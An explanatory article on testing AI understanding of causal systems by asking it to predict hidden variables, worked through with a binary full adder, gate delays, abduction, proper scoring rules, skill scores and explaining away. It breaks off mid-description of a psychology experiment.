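# Testing whether AI systems understand a causal system by asking them to predict its hidden variables

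## What does it mean to understand a causal system, and why test it by prediction?

A causal system is a set of things that affect one another according to rules, such as a heating system, a food web or an electronic circuit. One way to test whether an AI system understands a causal system is to tell it the values of some parts and ask it to predict the values of others. Similarly, a mechanic can test an apprentice by describing a car whose headlights are bright but whose engine will not turn over, and asking what condition the starter motor is probably in.

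In *Evaluating Understanding*, Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson (2017) developed tests of this kind for AI, partly out of concern about trust. Nobody can try out a general-purpose AI in every situation it will meet, and a program that has memorised its answers or picked up statistical patterns may do well until conditions change, then fail in ways that baffle its users. A program that understands why its old answers were right is more likely to cope. Understanding is internal, so an examiner has to infer it from what the system does, and a prediction is about the simplest thing to ask for.

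### Variables, states and causes

A variable is anything about a system that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas knob and the flame can each be at 0 (off), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), and the igniter is either pressed (1) or not (0). A state is the values of all the variables at one time. In one state, the gas is connected, the knob is at high, the igniter is pressed, the gas level and flame are high, and the meat is on the grill and well done. A guest who can see only the flame and the meat sees a partial state.

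The dynamics of a system are the rules that turn one state into the next. A kitchen timer has very simple dynamics. Its state is the number of seconds left, and its rule subtracts one every second until it reaches zero. Bieger and Thórisson write the general case as

S(t + δ) = F(S(t))

where S(t) is the state at time t, δ is a step of time and F is the whole set of rules. They compare F to laws of nature. Their full description of a world also lists the values that each variable may take, the starting state, and any invariants, meaning relations that hold in every state the system can reach. (The timer never shows less than zero.)

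A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The grill has three rules:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

So arrows run from the knob and the gas connection to the gas level, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame and the presence of meat to how well the meat is cooked. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are listed. The knob affects the flame only through the gas level, but in a diagram that omits the gas level, the arrow would run straight from the knob to the flame. The graph also holds less information than the rules, because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter but not that the two are multiplied.

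Observing a variable means reading the value its usual causes gave it, while intervening on it means setting its value from outside, overriding those causes and leaving every other rule alone. Suppose the gas is connected and the igniter pressed. A cook who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is at low. Now suppose the knob is at high and somebody forces the flame to low by some other means (the encyclopedia suggests kerosene and a match). The meat will still come out rare, because the flame still acts on it, but the cook can no longer infer the knob's position from the flame. A person who had learned only that low flames and low knobs go together would wrongly conclude that the knob is at low.

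### A binary adder

Bieger and Thórisson illustrate their tests with a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. When people add long numbers by hand, they work column by column, and each column may receive a carry from the column to its right. A full adder does this for one column in binary. Its inputs are the column's two digits, A and B, and the incoming carry, C. Its outputs are X, the digit that stays in the column, and Y, the carry that moves to the next column.

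The circuit consists of gates, small components that each turn two binary inputs into one binary output. An AND gate gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An OR gate gives 1 when at least one input is 1. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Between the inputs and the outputs lie three internal variables:

- P = A XOR B
- G = A AND B
- H = P AND C

and the outputs follow from them:

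- X = P XOR C
- Y = G OR H

P shows whether A and B differ. G is the carry that A and B produce alone, and H is the carry produced when exactly one of A and B is 1 and there is an incoming carry.

| A | B | C | P | G | H | X (sum) | Y (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
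| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the sixth row, A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1. A and B differ, so P is 1 and G is 0. P and C are both 1, so H is 1 and X is 0. Since H is 1, Y is 1. The outputs Y and X together read 10, which is binary for two, the sum of A, B and C. An invariant that is easy to miss in the table is that G and H are never both 1, because G can be 1 only when A and B are equal and H only when they differ.

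This adder has the same inputs and outputs as Bieger and Thórisson's, but its internal labels are simpler. Their circuit also contains delays, so a change at an input takes time to reach the outputs. We can ignore the delays until questions of timing come up.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

A person can know that it is raining without any idea why it is raining or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example to contrast knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces, with understanding, which seems to require connections. For example, someone understands why the coffee spilled when they connect the spill to the knee that jostled the table. Philosophers disagree about what these connections are, but one common answer is that they are causes, or dependence relations more generally.

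*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) puts the idea of understanding in a form that engineers can use. It defines a phenomenon as a group of variables and relations. An agent, human or machine, has models of the phenomenon, which are information structures it can use to predict, explain, make plans about or re-create the phenomenon. How well the agent understands the phenomenon depends on how many of its elements and relations the models represent (completeness) and how correctly they represent them (accuracy).

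Completeness and accuracy each come in degrees, and an agent can have much of one and little of the other. Suppose one agent's model of the adder includes only A, B and G, with the right rule connecting them. The model is accurate about those three variables but omits the other five. A second agent's model includes all eight variables but has one mistake: it computes Y as G AND H instead of G OR H. Because G and H are never both 1, this model always predicts a carry of 0, which is wrong in four of the eight rows. There may be no single answer to which agent understands the adder better, since Thórisson and colleagues offer no formula for trading completeness against accuracy and describe understanding as a gradient with several dimensions.

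They also divide a phenomenon's relations into inward ones, which hold among its own parts, and outward ones, which connect those parts with the rest of the world. In the adder, the link from P to X is inward. In a machine that adds long numbers, the carry Y of one adder is the input C of the next, and that link is outward for the first adder. On this theory, a technician who knows every gate but has no idea that the circuit does arithmetic understands the adder but not its relation to other things. A bookkeeper might understand that relation, knowing exactly what the circuit is for, but have little or no understanding of the internals because he knows nothing about the gates.

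We choose where to draw the boundary of a phenomenon. If the phenomenon is a single XOR gate, the wires connecting it to the rest of the adder are outward relations. Bieger and Thórisson concede that nobody should expect complete knowledge of the outward relations of anything complicated, because there may be an enormous number of them. A claim that a system "understands the adder" therefore means little until someone specifies which variables and relations count.

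On this account, understanding lies in the agent's models, and behaviour is only evidence of it. Thórisson and Kremelberg argue in *Do Machines Understand?* that an agent can complete a task by blindly following instructions, and can fail at one for reasons unrelated to understanding. They reject two opposing views. One holds that whatever can do a task must understand it. The other assumes that machines cannot understand, and concludes that any task a machine can do must not require understanding. Both views decide whether machines understand without studying the question.

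### Four kinds of evidence

Thórisson and colleagues propose at least four abilities to test, each of which could in principle run from 0 (no ability) to 1 (perfection). With the adder they might look like this:

1. Prediction: given that A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1, what is Y?
2. Goal achievement: with control over A and B, and with C in view, make X equal 1.
3. Explanation: why has G just changed to 1? If A was 1 all along and B has only now become 1, a good answer picks out B.
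4. Re-creation: build an OR gate out of an AND gate and three NOT gates (a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0).

They call prediction "the crudest form of evidence for understanding", because correlations are sometimes enough to predict correctly. In the adder, for example, the outputs X and Y differ for six of the eight input combinations. If all eight are equally common, an agent that knows nothing about gates can guess that X is the opposite of Y and be right three times in four. Yet X and Y vary together because they share causes, and neither affects the other.

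The same agent would do badly at the second test, achieving goals, because that generally requires knowing which variables act on which. If it wanted X to be 1, it might force Y to 0, which would not change X. However, Thórisson and colleagues warn that "hacks" and "back doors" can sometimes reach a goal without a proper causal model, so they rank explanation above goal achievement. Re-creation is perhaps the strongest evidence, since producing a model of the whole phenomenon exposes whatever the agent has left out. The researchers want all four tests in any proper assessment, because with fewer, an examiner may wrongly conclude that an agent understands a phenomenon or that it doesn't.

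Researchers who study world models, a system's internal representations of how an environment is arranged and changes, similarly disagree about the value of prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes researchers who value a world model mainly for interpreting the present situation from those who value it mainly for generating possible futures. A video generator can produce realistic footage and still lose track of hidden states or of what causes what. The team thinks understanding should come first and prediction should support it.

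One reason to test understanding by prediction is that the other tests also depend on abilities that have little to do with the phenomenon. To drive a car, a robot needs models of its own sensors and limbs as well as of the car, and a failure could come from any of these models. As for explanation, Bieger and Thórisson wrote in 2017 that virtually all AI systems lacked the ability to explain anything. Language models now produce explanations on request, but someone still has to judge whether a fluent explanation is a good one. A prediction question about the adder, by contrast, has an answer that anyone can compute from the rules, and an examiner can test one gate at a time.

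Bieger and Thórisson also use "prediction" far more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to cover any inference from known values to unknown ones, forwards or backwards in time. For example, if the output of an AND gate was 1, an agent that understands the gate should be able to say that both inputs were 1. An examiner can also ask about interventions, such as what happens to X if somebody sets Y to 0 by hand. X doesn't change, but an agent that had learned only the correlation between X and Y would have no way to know that.

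### What-if questions and lookup tables

In a rival account, Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed if the conditions had been different. It therefore answers what he called "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long charged wire. The explanation includes the wire's charge and shape, because changing either would change the field, but leaves out its colour, which has no effect on the field.

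A slightly stronger claim is that understanding is simply the ability to answer such questions. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski came close to this view in 2015 when they called correct what-if inferences a "natural measure of understanding" and linked deeper understanding to a wider range of accurate answers. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends their idea to artefacts, where the questions can also be about changes to a design. For the adder, one might ask what would happen to Y if an AND gate replaced the OR gate.

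The two accounts recommend many of the same test questions. They differ on a system that answers every what-if question correctly by some unknown means. On the what-if account, at least in its strong form, there is nothing more to find out. Thórisson and colleagues treat the answers as evidence about the system's models, which could still be poor.

What-if questions also vary in how easy they are to grade. For a circuit with known rules, the correct conclusion can be calculated, but open-ended questions have no single correct conclusion. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces *WhatIfBench*, which tests language models on 220 open-ended questions, each with its own grading guide. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about the humanities and social sciences, and 28 mix the two.

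Aaron Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, doubted that a line separates real understanding from everything else. Writing about the understanding of symbols, he argued that the ordinary word covers a complex cluster of capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines have different subsets of them. Simple computers already have some that filing cabinets lack. He thought that asking which capabilities are necessary for *real* understanding assumes the everyday word is more precise than it is. Sloman goes further than Thórisson and colleagues, who treat understanding as a matter of degree but still measure it by the completeness and accuracy of models.

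Sloman did not conclude that behaviour is enough to establish understanding. He imagined a programmer preparing a huge lookup table that held the right response to every question in a test. The table would pass, but it might fail on the next question the programmer had not foreseen. The adder's truth table is a lookup table of this kind. A program that stored its eight rows could answer any question about the undisturbed circuit, including questions about P, G and H. But if A and B are both 1, C is 0, and somebody forces P to 1, then X becomes 1, and no row of the table has that combination. A longer table could include the interventions, and for eight variables someone could write it out by hand. But a circuit with thirty inputs needs more than a billion rows even without interventions.

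## What does a prediction test ask, and how is an answer scored?

Each item in a prediction test gives the system the values of some variables, called the input information, and a query to complete. Bieger and Thórisson write both as sets of triples. Each triple consists of a variable, a time and the variable's value at that time, so (A, 0, 1) means that A is 1 at time 0. The examiner can leave parts of a triple blank in the query, but not in the input information.

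Each triple covers a single moment, so "A stays at 1" is written as a series of triples: (A, 0, 1), (A, 1, 1), (A, 2, 1) and so on. Such a series would be pointless without delays, because the adder's outputs would follow instantly from its inputs. In Bieger and Thórisson's circuit, the delays are separate components, each with its own length. A simpler design would have every gate take one step to respond.

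### The adder with delays

If a gate takes one step, its output depends on the values its inputs had one step earlier. For example, X at time 1 is the XOR of P and C at time 0. Suppose all five gate outputs (P, G, H, X and Y) are 0 at time 0, and A is held at 1, B at 0 and C at 1 from then on. When will X and Y be 1?

The truth table gives the final values, X = 0 and Y = 1, but the circuit takes three steps to reach them.

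- At time 1, P becomes 1, because A and B differed at time 0. X also becomes 1, because at time 0 C was 1 and P was still 0.
- At time 2, X goes back to 0 and H becomes 1, because P and C were both 1 at time 1. Y is still 0, since G and H were both 0 at time 1.
- At time 3, Y becomes 1, because H was 1 at time 2. Nothing changes after that.

| Time | P | G | H | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
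| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So X is 1 at time 1 and 0 from time 2, while Y is 0 up to time 2 and 1 from time 3. Read together as a binary number, Y and X give 0, then 1, then 0 again, then 2. Someone who knew the truth table but not the delays would expect 2 from the start.

### Four kinds of question

With this input information, an examiner can ask four kinds of question, depending on which part of the query is blank.

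1. Nothing omitted: (Y, 2, 1). Will Y be 1 at time 2? No.
2. Values omitted: (X, 1, ?) and (Y, 1, ?). What will X and Y be at time 1? X will be 1 and Y will be 0.
3. Times omitted: (X, ?, 1). When, if ever, will X be 1? Only at time 1.
4. Variables omitted: (?, 2, 1). Which gate outputs will be 1 at time 2? P and H.

A system can get the yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing. The question about times is harder to guess because the system has to track X through every step, and the answer may be "never", as it would be for G. An examiner can also leave different parts blank in different triples, or ask about a range, as in "Will X be 1 at any time before time 5?"

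A gate's rule can be used in either direction, so the query can also be about an earlier time than the input information. If C was 1 at time 1 and X was 1 at time 2, then P must have been 0 at time 1, so A and B must have been equal at time 0. The query can also be about the same time as the input information. If H is 1 at time 2, then P and C were both 1 at time 1, so X is 0 at time 2.

### Answers with several possibilities

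In the backward example, A and B were equal, but they could both have been 0 or both have been 1. Reasoning from effects to possible causes (abduction) often leaves several answers open, whereas reasoning from a full set of causes to their effects (deduction) gives one answer in a circuit without randomness. Bieger and Thórisson therefore let the system reply with a set of answers, each made up of a completed version of the query and a confidence. If all input combinations were equally likely beforehand, the right reply here is "both 0" and "both 1", each with a confidence of 1/2.

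Each answer gives a value for every queried variable. Suppose the circuit has settled, X is 1 and Y is 0, and the query is for the values of A, B and C. The outputs read 01, so exactly one input is 1. The right reply contains three answers (only A is 1, only B is 1, only C is 1), each with a confidence of 1/3. A system could instead report that A, B and C each have a 1/3 chance of being 1, which is true but leaves out that exactly one of them is 1. Treating the three chances as independent would give a total probability of 5/9 to combinations that cannot occur, such as all three inputs being 0.

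Missing information can also leave a forward question with more than one possible answer. If the timing question had not given the starting values of the gate outputs, X at time 1 could be either 0 or 1, because it is the opposite of P at time 0. Y at time 3 would still be 1, because the starting values no longer affect it by then.

Bieger and Thórisson note that test designers often give the system enough information to determine a single correct value. This makes scoring easy, but such a test cannot show whether the system recognises when the information is insufficient.

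### Exact match, partial credit and baselines

When there is only one correct answer, the simplest scoring method is exact match, which gives one point if every part of the answer is right and zero otherwise. Partial credit gives a fraction of a point for each correct part.

Suppose two systems must predict all five gate outputs at time 2. The first applies every gate's rule correctly but ignores the delays, so it gives the values from the last row of the table. The second uses no knowledge of circuits and copies the starting state, answering 0 for everything. Both score zero under exact match. With partial credit, the first scores 4/5, because it is wrong only about Y, and the second scores 3/5. Partial credit is also more useful for diagnosis here, since an error in Y alone suggests that the system has overlooked a delay.

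But partial credit can also put the wrong system ahead. At time 1, the system with the correct rule for every gate gets only P and G right and scores 2/5, because it makes the same timing mistake on the other three variables. The copier, which has no rules, gets G, H and Y right and scores 3/5.

Copying the initial state scores well whenever most things stay the same. If the query at time 3 also included A, B and C, which are held fixed, the copier's score would rise from 2/5 to 5/8 without any better understanding of the circuit. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict a grid of cells after a series of changes, and found that copying the initial grid gave the right value for about half the cells even after 64 changes. Copying is therefore a useful baseline, meaning a score that a system can reach without understanding the phenomenon. A score of 55% would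 be much weaker evidence of understanding if the baseline were 50% than if it were 10%.

Another baseline is random guessing, which has a 1/2 chance of getting one binary value right but only a 1/32 chance of getting all five gate outputs right. A system that doesn't understand the circuit can often do better, as with the trick of answering that X is the opposite of Y. Even a system that always answers 0 is right about G in six of the eight rows of the truth table. The fairest baseline is therefore the best simple strategy the examiner can think of.

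### Scoring probabilities

Exact match works poorly when the input information leaves the answer open. For example, if the settled adder has X at 1 and Y at 0, and all eight input combinations were equally likely beforehand, the correct posterior, which is the probability that A is 1 given the input information, is 1/3.

The examiner could look up the actual value of A and mark "yes" or "no" as right or wrong. But "no" would be right two times in three, whether the system had worked out the posterior or just treated A = 0 as certain. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that forecasts can favour the same outcome while giving it very different probabilities. Asking for probabilities doesn't help if the examiner then checks only which answer the system rates most likely. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*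 (2026) notes that a system's probabilities can change without affecting its accuracy, as long as the answer it rates most likely stays the same.

Training often has the same limitation. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Under that reward, a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer.

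An obvious remedy, giving the system a score equal to the probability it assigned to the true value, encourages exaggeration. If a system correctly works out that A has a 1/3 chance of being 1 and reports this, it scores 1/3 when A is 1 and 2/3 when A is 0, for an average of 5/9. It would do better to claim it was certain that A is 0, because it would then score 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 2/3. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this method, the linear score, as intuitively appealing but improper.

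A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster can never expect to do better by stating probabilities other than the ones it believes. It is *strictly proper* if stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster that believes an event has probability 1/3 does equally well by saying 1/3 or 1/100.

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from weather forecasting. When Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to judge forecasts. Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put it. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is

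(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that the outcome is 1, and y is the actual outcome, 0 or 1. It is a penalty, so lower is better.

In the adder question, A is 1 with probability 1/3. A system that answers 1/3 receives a penalty of (1/3 − 1)² = 4/9 when A is 1, and (1/3 − 0)² = 1/9 when A is 0. Its expected score is

1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9.

A system that answers 1 receives no penalty when A is 1 and a penalty of 1 when A is 0, so its expected penalty is 2/3. This is three times the expected penalty of 2/9 for answering 1/3, the correct probability that A is 1. Answering 0 gives an expected penalty of 1/3, and answering 1/2 gives 1/4.

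All these numbers follow from one formula. If q is the correct posterior, the expected Brier score of an answer p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when p equals q, which makes the rule strictly proper. The second term, 2/9 here, comes from uncertainty that reasoning cannot remove.

Papers define the Brier score slightly differently. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for every possible outcome and put a minus sign in front, so higher scores are better. In their version, the two expected scores are −4/9 and −4/3. Examiners also have to decide how to score missing answers, since a system could otherwise improve its average by skipping hard questions. In its strategy-game forecasts, *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a missing probability for a yes-or-no event a Brier score of 1, the worst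 possible.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalises a forecaster by −log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In the adder question, suppose one system says that A is certainly 0 and another says there is a 70% chance that A is 1. The first system gets a slightly better Brier score (about 0.33 against 0.36). The second gets a better logarithmic score, because A is 1 a third of the time and the first system then receives an infinite penalty.

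There is a good case for using the logarithmic score in tests of understanding, because it heavily penalizes calling a possible state impossible, which is a serious error about how the causal system works. But a single such error can outweigh hundreds of good answers. An examiner who wants to measure an AI system's overall performance may therefore prefer the Brier score, and could count false claims of impossibility separately.

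Proper scoring rules guarantee only that honest probabilities do best on average. On any one question, an overconfident system may score better by luck. In the adder question, for example, a system that answers 1 scores better than one that answers 1/3 whenever A is 1. Weather forecasters have to average over many forecasts because nobody can look up the true probability of rain. But when a circuit's rules and input probabilities are known, an examiner can calculate the posterior and score the answer against it, for example by the squared difference between the two, (p − q)². The score then doesn't depend on which value the hidden variable happened to take.

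### Between a floor and a ceiling

A raw score can be hard to interpret because the best possible score depends on the questions. A system with an average Brier score of 2/9 has done as well as possible if every question is like the one about A. But if the questions are about the outputs of a circuit whose inputs and starting state are all given, the best possible score is 0, and 2/9 is nearly as bad as the 1/4 a system would get by always answering 1/2. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that scores for weather forecasts are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others.

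One solution is to place each score between a floor, which a simple baseline would reach, and a ceiling, which an ideal predictor would reach. Meteorologists do this with a skill score:

skill = (baseline's penalty − system's penalty) / (baseline's penalty − ideal predictor's penalty)

A skill of 0 means the system did as well as the baseline, and 1 means it matched the ideal. Negative values mean it did worse than the baseline.

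The skill score depends heavily on how the ideal forecaster is defined. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the ideal is usually a forecaster that was certain of whatever actually happened, which has a Brier penalty of 0. In the adder question, a natural baseline is 1/2, the probability that A was 1 before anyone looked at the outputs, with an expected penalty of 1/4. By the meteorologists' standard of a perfect forecaster, a system that gave the correct posterior of 1/3 would have an expected skill of only 1/9, because it would be penalized for not knowing something its information did not reveal. If the ideal forecaster instead has the same information as the system, its expected penalty is 2/9 and the system's skill is 1. This second standard is clearly better for a test of understanding, since the first treats irreducible uncertainty as a fault in the system.

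*AlphaBet* makes a related distinction between an *information gap* and a *reporting gap*. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast that all the available evidence would support and the best forecast that the evidence an agent has collected would support. The reporting gap is the difference between the best forecast from the collected evidence and the forecast the agent states. When the examiner supplies all the input information, only the reporting gap is due to the system. The ceiling that Li and colleagues use assumes complete knowledge of the state of a simulated world. The models see only reports about that world, so a model could fall short of the ceiling without making any mistake.

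On some questions, a system that knows nothing about adders can score as well as the ideal predictor. If the input information says only that X is 1, then A is 1 in two of the four remaining rows, so its probability is still 1/2, which is also what a system with no knowledge of adders would answer if it were well calibrated. Such a question can reveal overconfidence but not understanding of the circuit.

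When the gap is narrow but not zero, small errors can change the skill score greatly. In the question with X at 1 and Y at 0, the floor and ceiling are only 1/36 apart, so a system that answered 1 would have a skill of −15. It is usually safer to add up the penalties over many questions before dividing, as Li and colleagues do for their forecasts of quantities.

Gneiting and Raftery point out another weakness of skill scores, which is that they are generally improper even when built from a proper rule. A forecaster can sometimes score better by misreporting, although for the Brier skill score this advantage becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The problem arises when the floor or ceiling depends on how events turn out. An examiner with a fully known circuit can avoid it by calculating both in advance. The skill score is then the original penalty with its sign reversed, multiplied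 by one constant and shifted by another, so the best answer stays the same.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) calculates an ideal predictor for a much harder task. A language model is given a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts its output for a new input. The program runs on a tiny imaginary computer with five kinds of instruction. Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs a higher prior probability (the probability before any examples). Their ideal predictor discards every program that conflicts with the examples and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

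In a smaller version of the task, the ideal predictor's expected logarithmic penalty fell from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits after eight. (One bit is the penalty for giving the correct answer a probability of 1/2.) Because the best achievable expected score improves with more examples, a penalty of 2 bits would be impressive before the first example but poor after the eighth. A baseline that ignored the inputs and used only the frequencies of past outputs was still 2.2 bits worse than the ideal predictor after twelve examples.

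Scoring accuracy alone would have hidden how far the language models' probabilities were from the ideal predictor's. On the full task, the models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 sets of probabilities the researchers could obtain were farther from the ideal predictor's than those of a baseline that pressed keys at random.

Ozelim and Zenil told the models that a fixed program produced the examples, but not what kind of computer it ran on or which programs were more likely. The models may have updated sensibly from different starting assumptions, so the results don't show that they reasoned badly. The researchers say that settling the question would require a test that disclosed the missing details.

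The adder question has the same weakness if the examiner doesn't say how common each input combination is. If all eight are equally likely and the outputs are X = 1 and Y = 0, the probability that A is 1 is 1/3. But if A is 1 nine times out of ten, B and C are each 1 half the time, and all three are independent, the same outputs make that probability 9/11. A system that answered 9/11 might understand the adder perfectly but have assumed different input frequencies.

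## How does the position of the hidden variable change the reasoning needed?

A mechanic who knows that a car's battery is flat can predict that the headlights won't work, but one who knows only that the headlights don't work has to consider the battery, the fuse and the switch.

Bieger and Thórisson point out that a hidden variable's position in the causal graph determines the kind of reasoning needed to predict it. The variable can be downstream of the known ones, with arrows leading from them to it. It can also be upstream, or off to one side, connected to the known variables only through a shared cause or a shared effect. To illustrate this with the adder, we assume that the circuit has settled, so delays no longer matter, and that all eight input combinations are equally likely.

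### From causes to effects and back

Working out X = 0 and Y = 1 from inputs of 1, 0 and 1 is deduction that follows the circuit forward, one gate at a time. A system that understands the gates should always get it right, because the inputs determine every other value.

Sometimes we can determine Y without knowing every input. If A and B are both 1, Y is 1 whatever C is. But if we know only that A is 1, Y is 1 in three of the four remaining rows, so the right answer is a probability of 3/4.

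If we know the outputs and want to infer A, we need abduction. If X and Y are both 1, all three inputs must be 1. If X is 1 and Y is 0, the probability that A is 1 is only 1/3, as we have seen. The circuit maps eight input combinations to four output combinations, so some information about the inputs is lost. Even a system that fully understands a phenomenon therefore can't guarantee that its abductions are correct.

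One way to do abduction is by repeated deduction: try every input combination, work out its outputs, keep the combinations that match and add up their probabilities. Another is to use Bayes' rule. If we know only that Y is 1, then

P(A = 1 | Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) × P(A = 1) / P(Y = 1) = (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the answer to a forward question. The other two depend on how common each input is and on everything else that could make Y equal 1.

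When people infer a cause from its effect, they often neglect how common the possible causes are. In a well-known problem, people estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, and many overlook how rare the disease is. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews evidence that people make this mistake less often when the problem gives a specific cause for false positives, benign cysts. An examiner can therefore make an abductive question easier by mentioning the rival causes.

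### Reasoning sideways

Neither of the adder's outputs affects the other, but the same three inputs cause both. If we know that X is 1 and want Y, we can reason back from X to the inputs and then forward to Y. Four input combinations make X equal 1, and only one of them (all three inputs at 1) also makes Y equal 1. The probability that Y is 1 is therefore 1/4, down from 1/2 before we knew X.

Someone who had only tallied past outputs would also answer 1/4, so a correct answer here is weaker evidence of understanding than one that requires deduction through several gates.

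The hidden variable can also share an effect with a known one, as when A and B both affect Y. If we know only that A is 1, the probability that B is 1 is still 1/2, because the inputs are independent. But if we also know that Y is 0, B must be 0, because two 1s would have produced a carry. Bieger and Thórisson describe this reasoning as deduction to a common effect, followed by abduction. It works only if the input includes information about that effect or about variables further downstream.

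### How one value can make others independent

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if this holds once you know the third. In the gas grill, the knob affects the flame only through the gas level, so a cook who knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame by looking at the knob.

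Three rules cover the simplest cases:

- If one variable affects another only through a third, knowing the third makes them independent.
- If two variables are connected only by a common cause, knowing that cause makes them independent.
- If two variables are connected only by a common effect, they start out independent, and knowing the effect usually makes them dependent.

Variables in a real system are often connected by several paths, and a prediction has to account for all of them. In the adder, A affects Y through both P and G, and learning that A is 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. If we already know that P is 1 and G is 0, then Y equals C, and its probability of being 1 is 1/2 whatever A is. But knowing P alone doesn't always make A irrelevant to Y. If P is 0, then A and B are equal, so if we then learn that A is 1, we can infer that G is 1 and therefore that Y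 is 1.

The value of P also changes the relationship between X and Y. If P is 0, X equals C and Y equals G. Since C and G are independent, knowing X no longer helps predict Y, and the probability that Y is 1 returns to 1/2. If P is 1, X is the opposite of C and Y equals C, so X and Y always differ. When X is 1, someone who had only a tally of X and Y would answer 1/4 in both cases and be wrong in both. Adding P to the input is therefore an easy way to make a sideways question more demanding.

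Two variables can also be independent because of their probabilities, even when the graph connects them. Arrows lead from A through P to X, but X alone gives no information about A when all input combinations are equally likely. If B and C were each 1 only one time in ten, with all inputs still independent, seeing X at 1 would raise the probability that A is 1 from 1/2 to 0.82. Bieger and Thórisson require some causal chain between the input information and the query. The adder shows that this isn't enough, so an examiner should also calculate whether the input information changes the answer.

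### Explaining away

If a lawn is wet, it probably rained or somebody left the sprinkler on. Finding out that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. This is called *explaining away*. Once we know that an effect occurred, learning that one cause was present lowers the probability of another.

It happens in the adder too. A carry (Y = 1) requires at least two of the three inputs to be 1.

| What we know | Probability that A is 1 |
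|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| Y = 1 | 3/4 |
| Y = 1 and B = 1 | 2/3 |
| Y = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 | 1/2 |
| Y = 1 and B = 0 | 1 |

Learning that B is 1 only partly explains the carry, because A or C must also be 1. Once C is known to be 1 too, the carry is fully explained and the probability that A is 1 returns to its starting value. If B is 0 instead, A and C must both be 1.

In abduction, a new fact can raise or lower the probability of a cause, so a system has to be ready to revise its answer. Deduction from a full set of causes doesn't require this, because once we know A, B and C, no further observation of the undisturbed circuit can change the answer for Y.

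The direction of the change depends on the rule, which the causal graph doesn't show. Suppose we know that P, the XOR of A and B, is 0, and that A is 1 with probability 1/2. If we then learn that B is 1, A must also be 1, so finding one cause has made the other more likely. A system that had only learned to lower its estimate for one cause whenever another appears would get this question wrong.

### How people and language models explain away

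Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, note that people usually explain away, but less than the causal structure implies. Some of the evidence comes from *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, in which Rehder and Waldmann (2017) gave 48 undergraduates problems with two causes and one common effect. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students were told, for example, that a society had low mobility and low urbanization, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to have low interest in religion.

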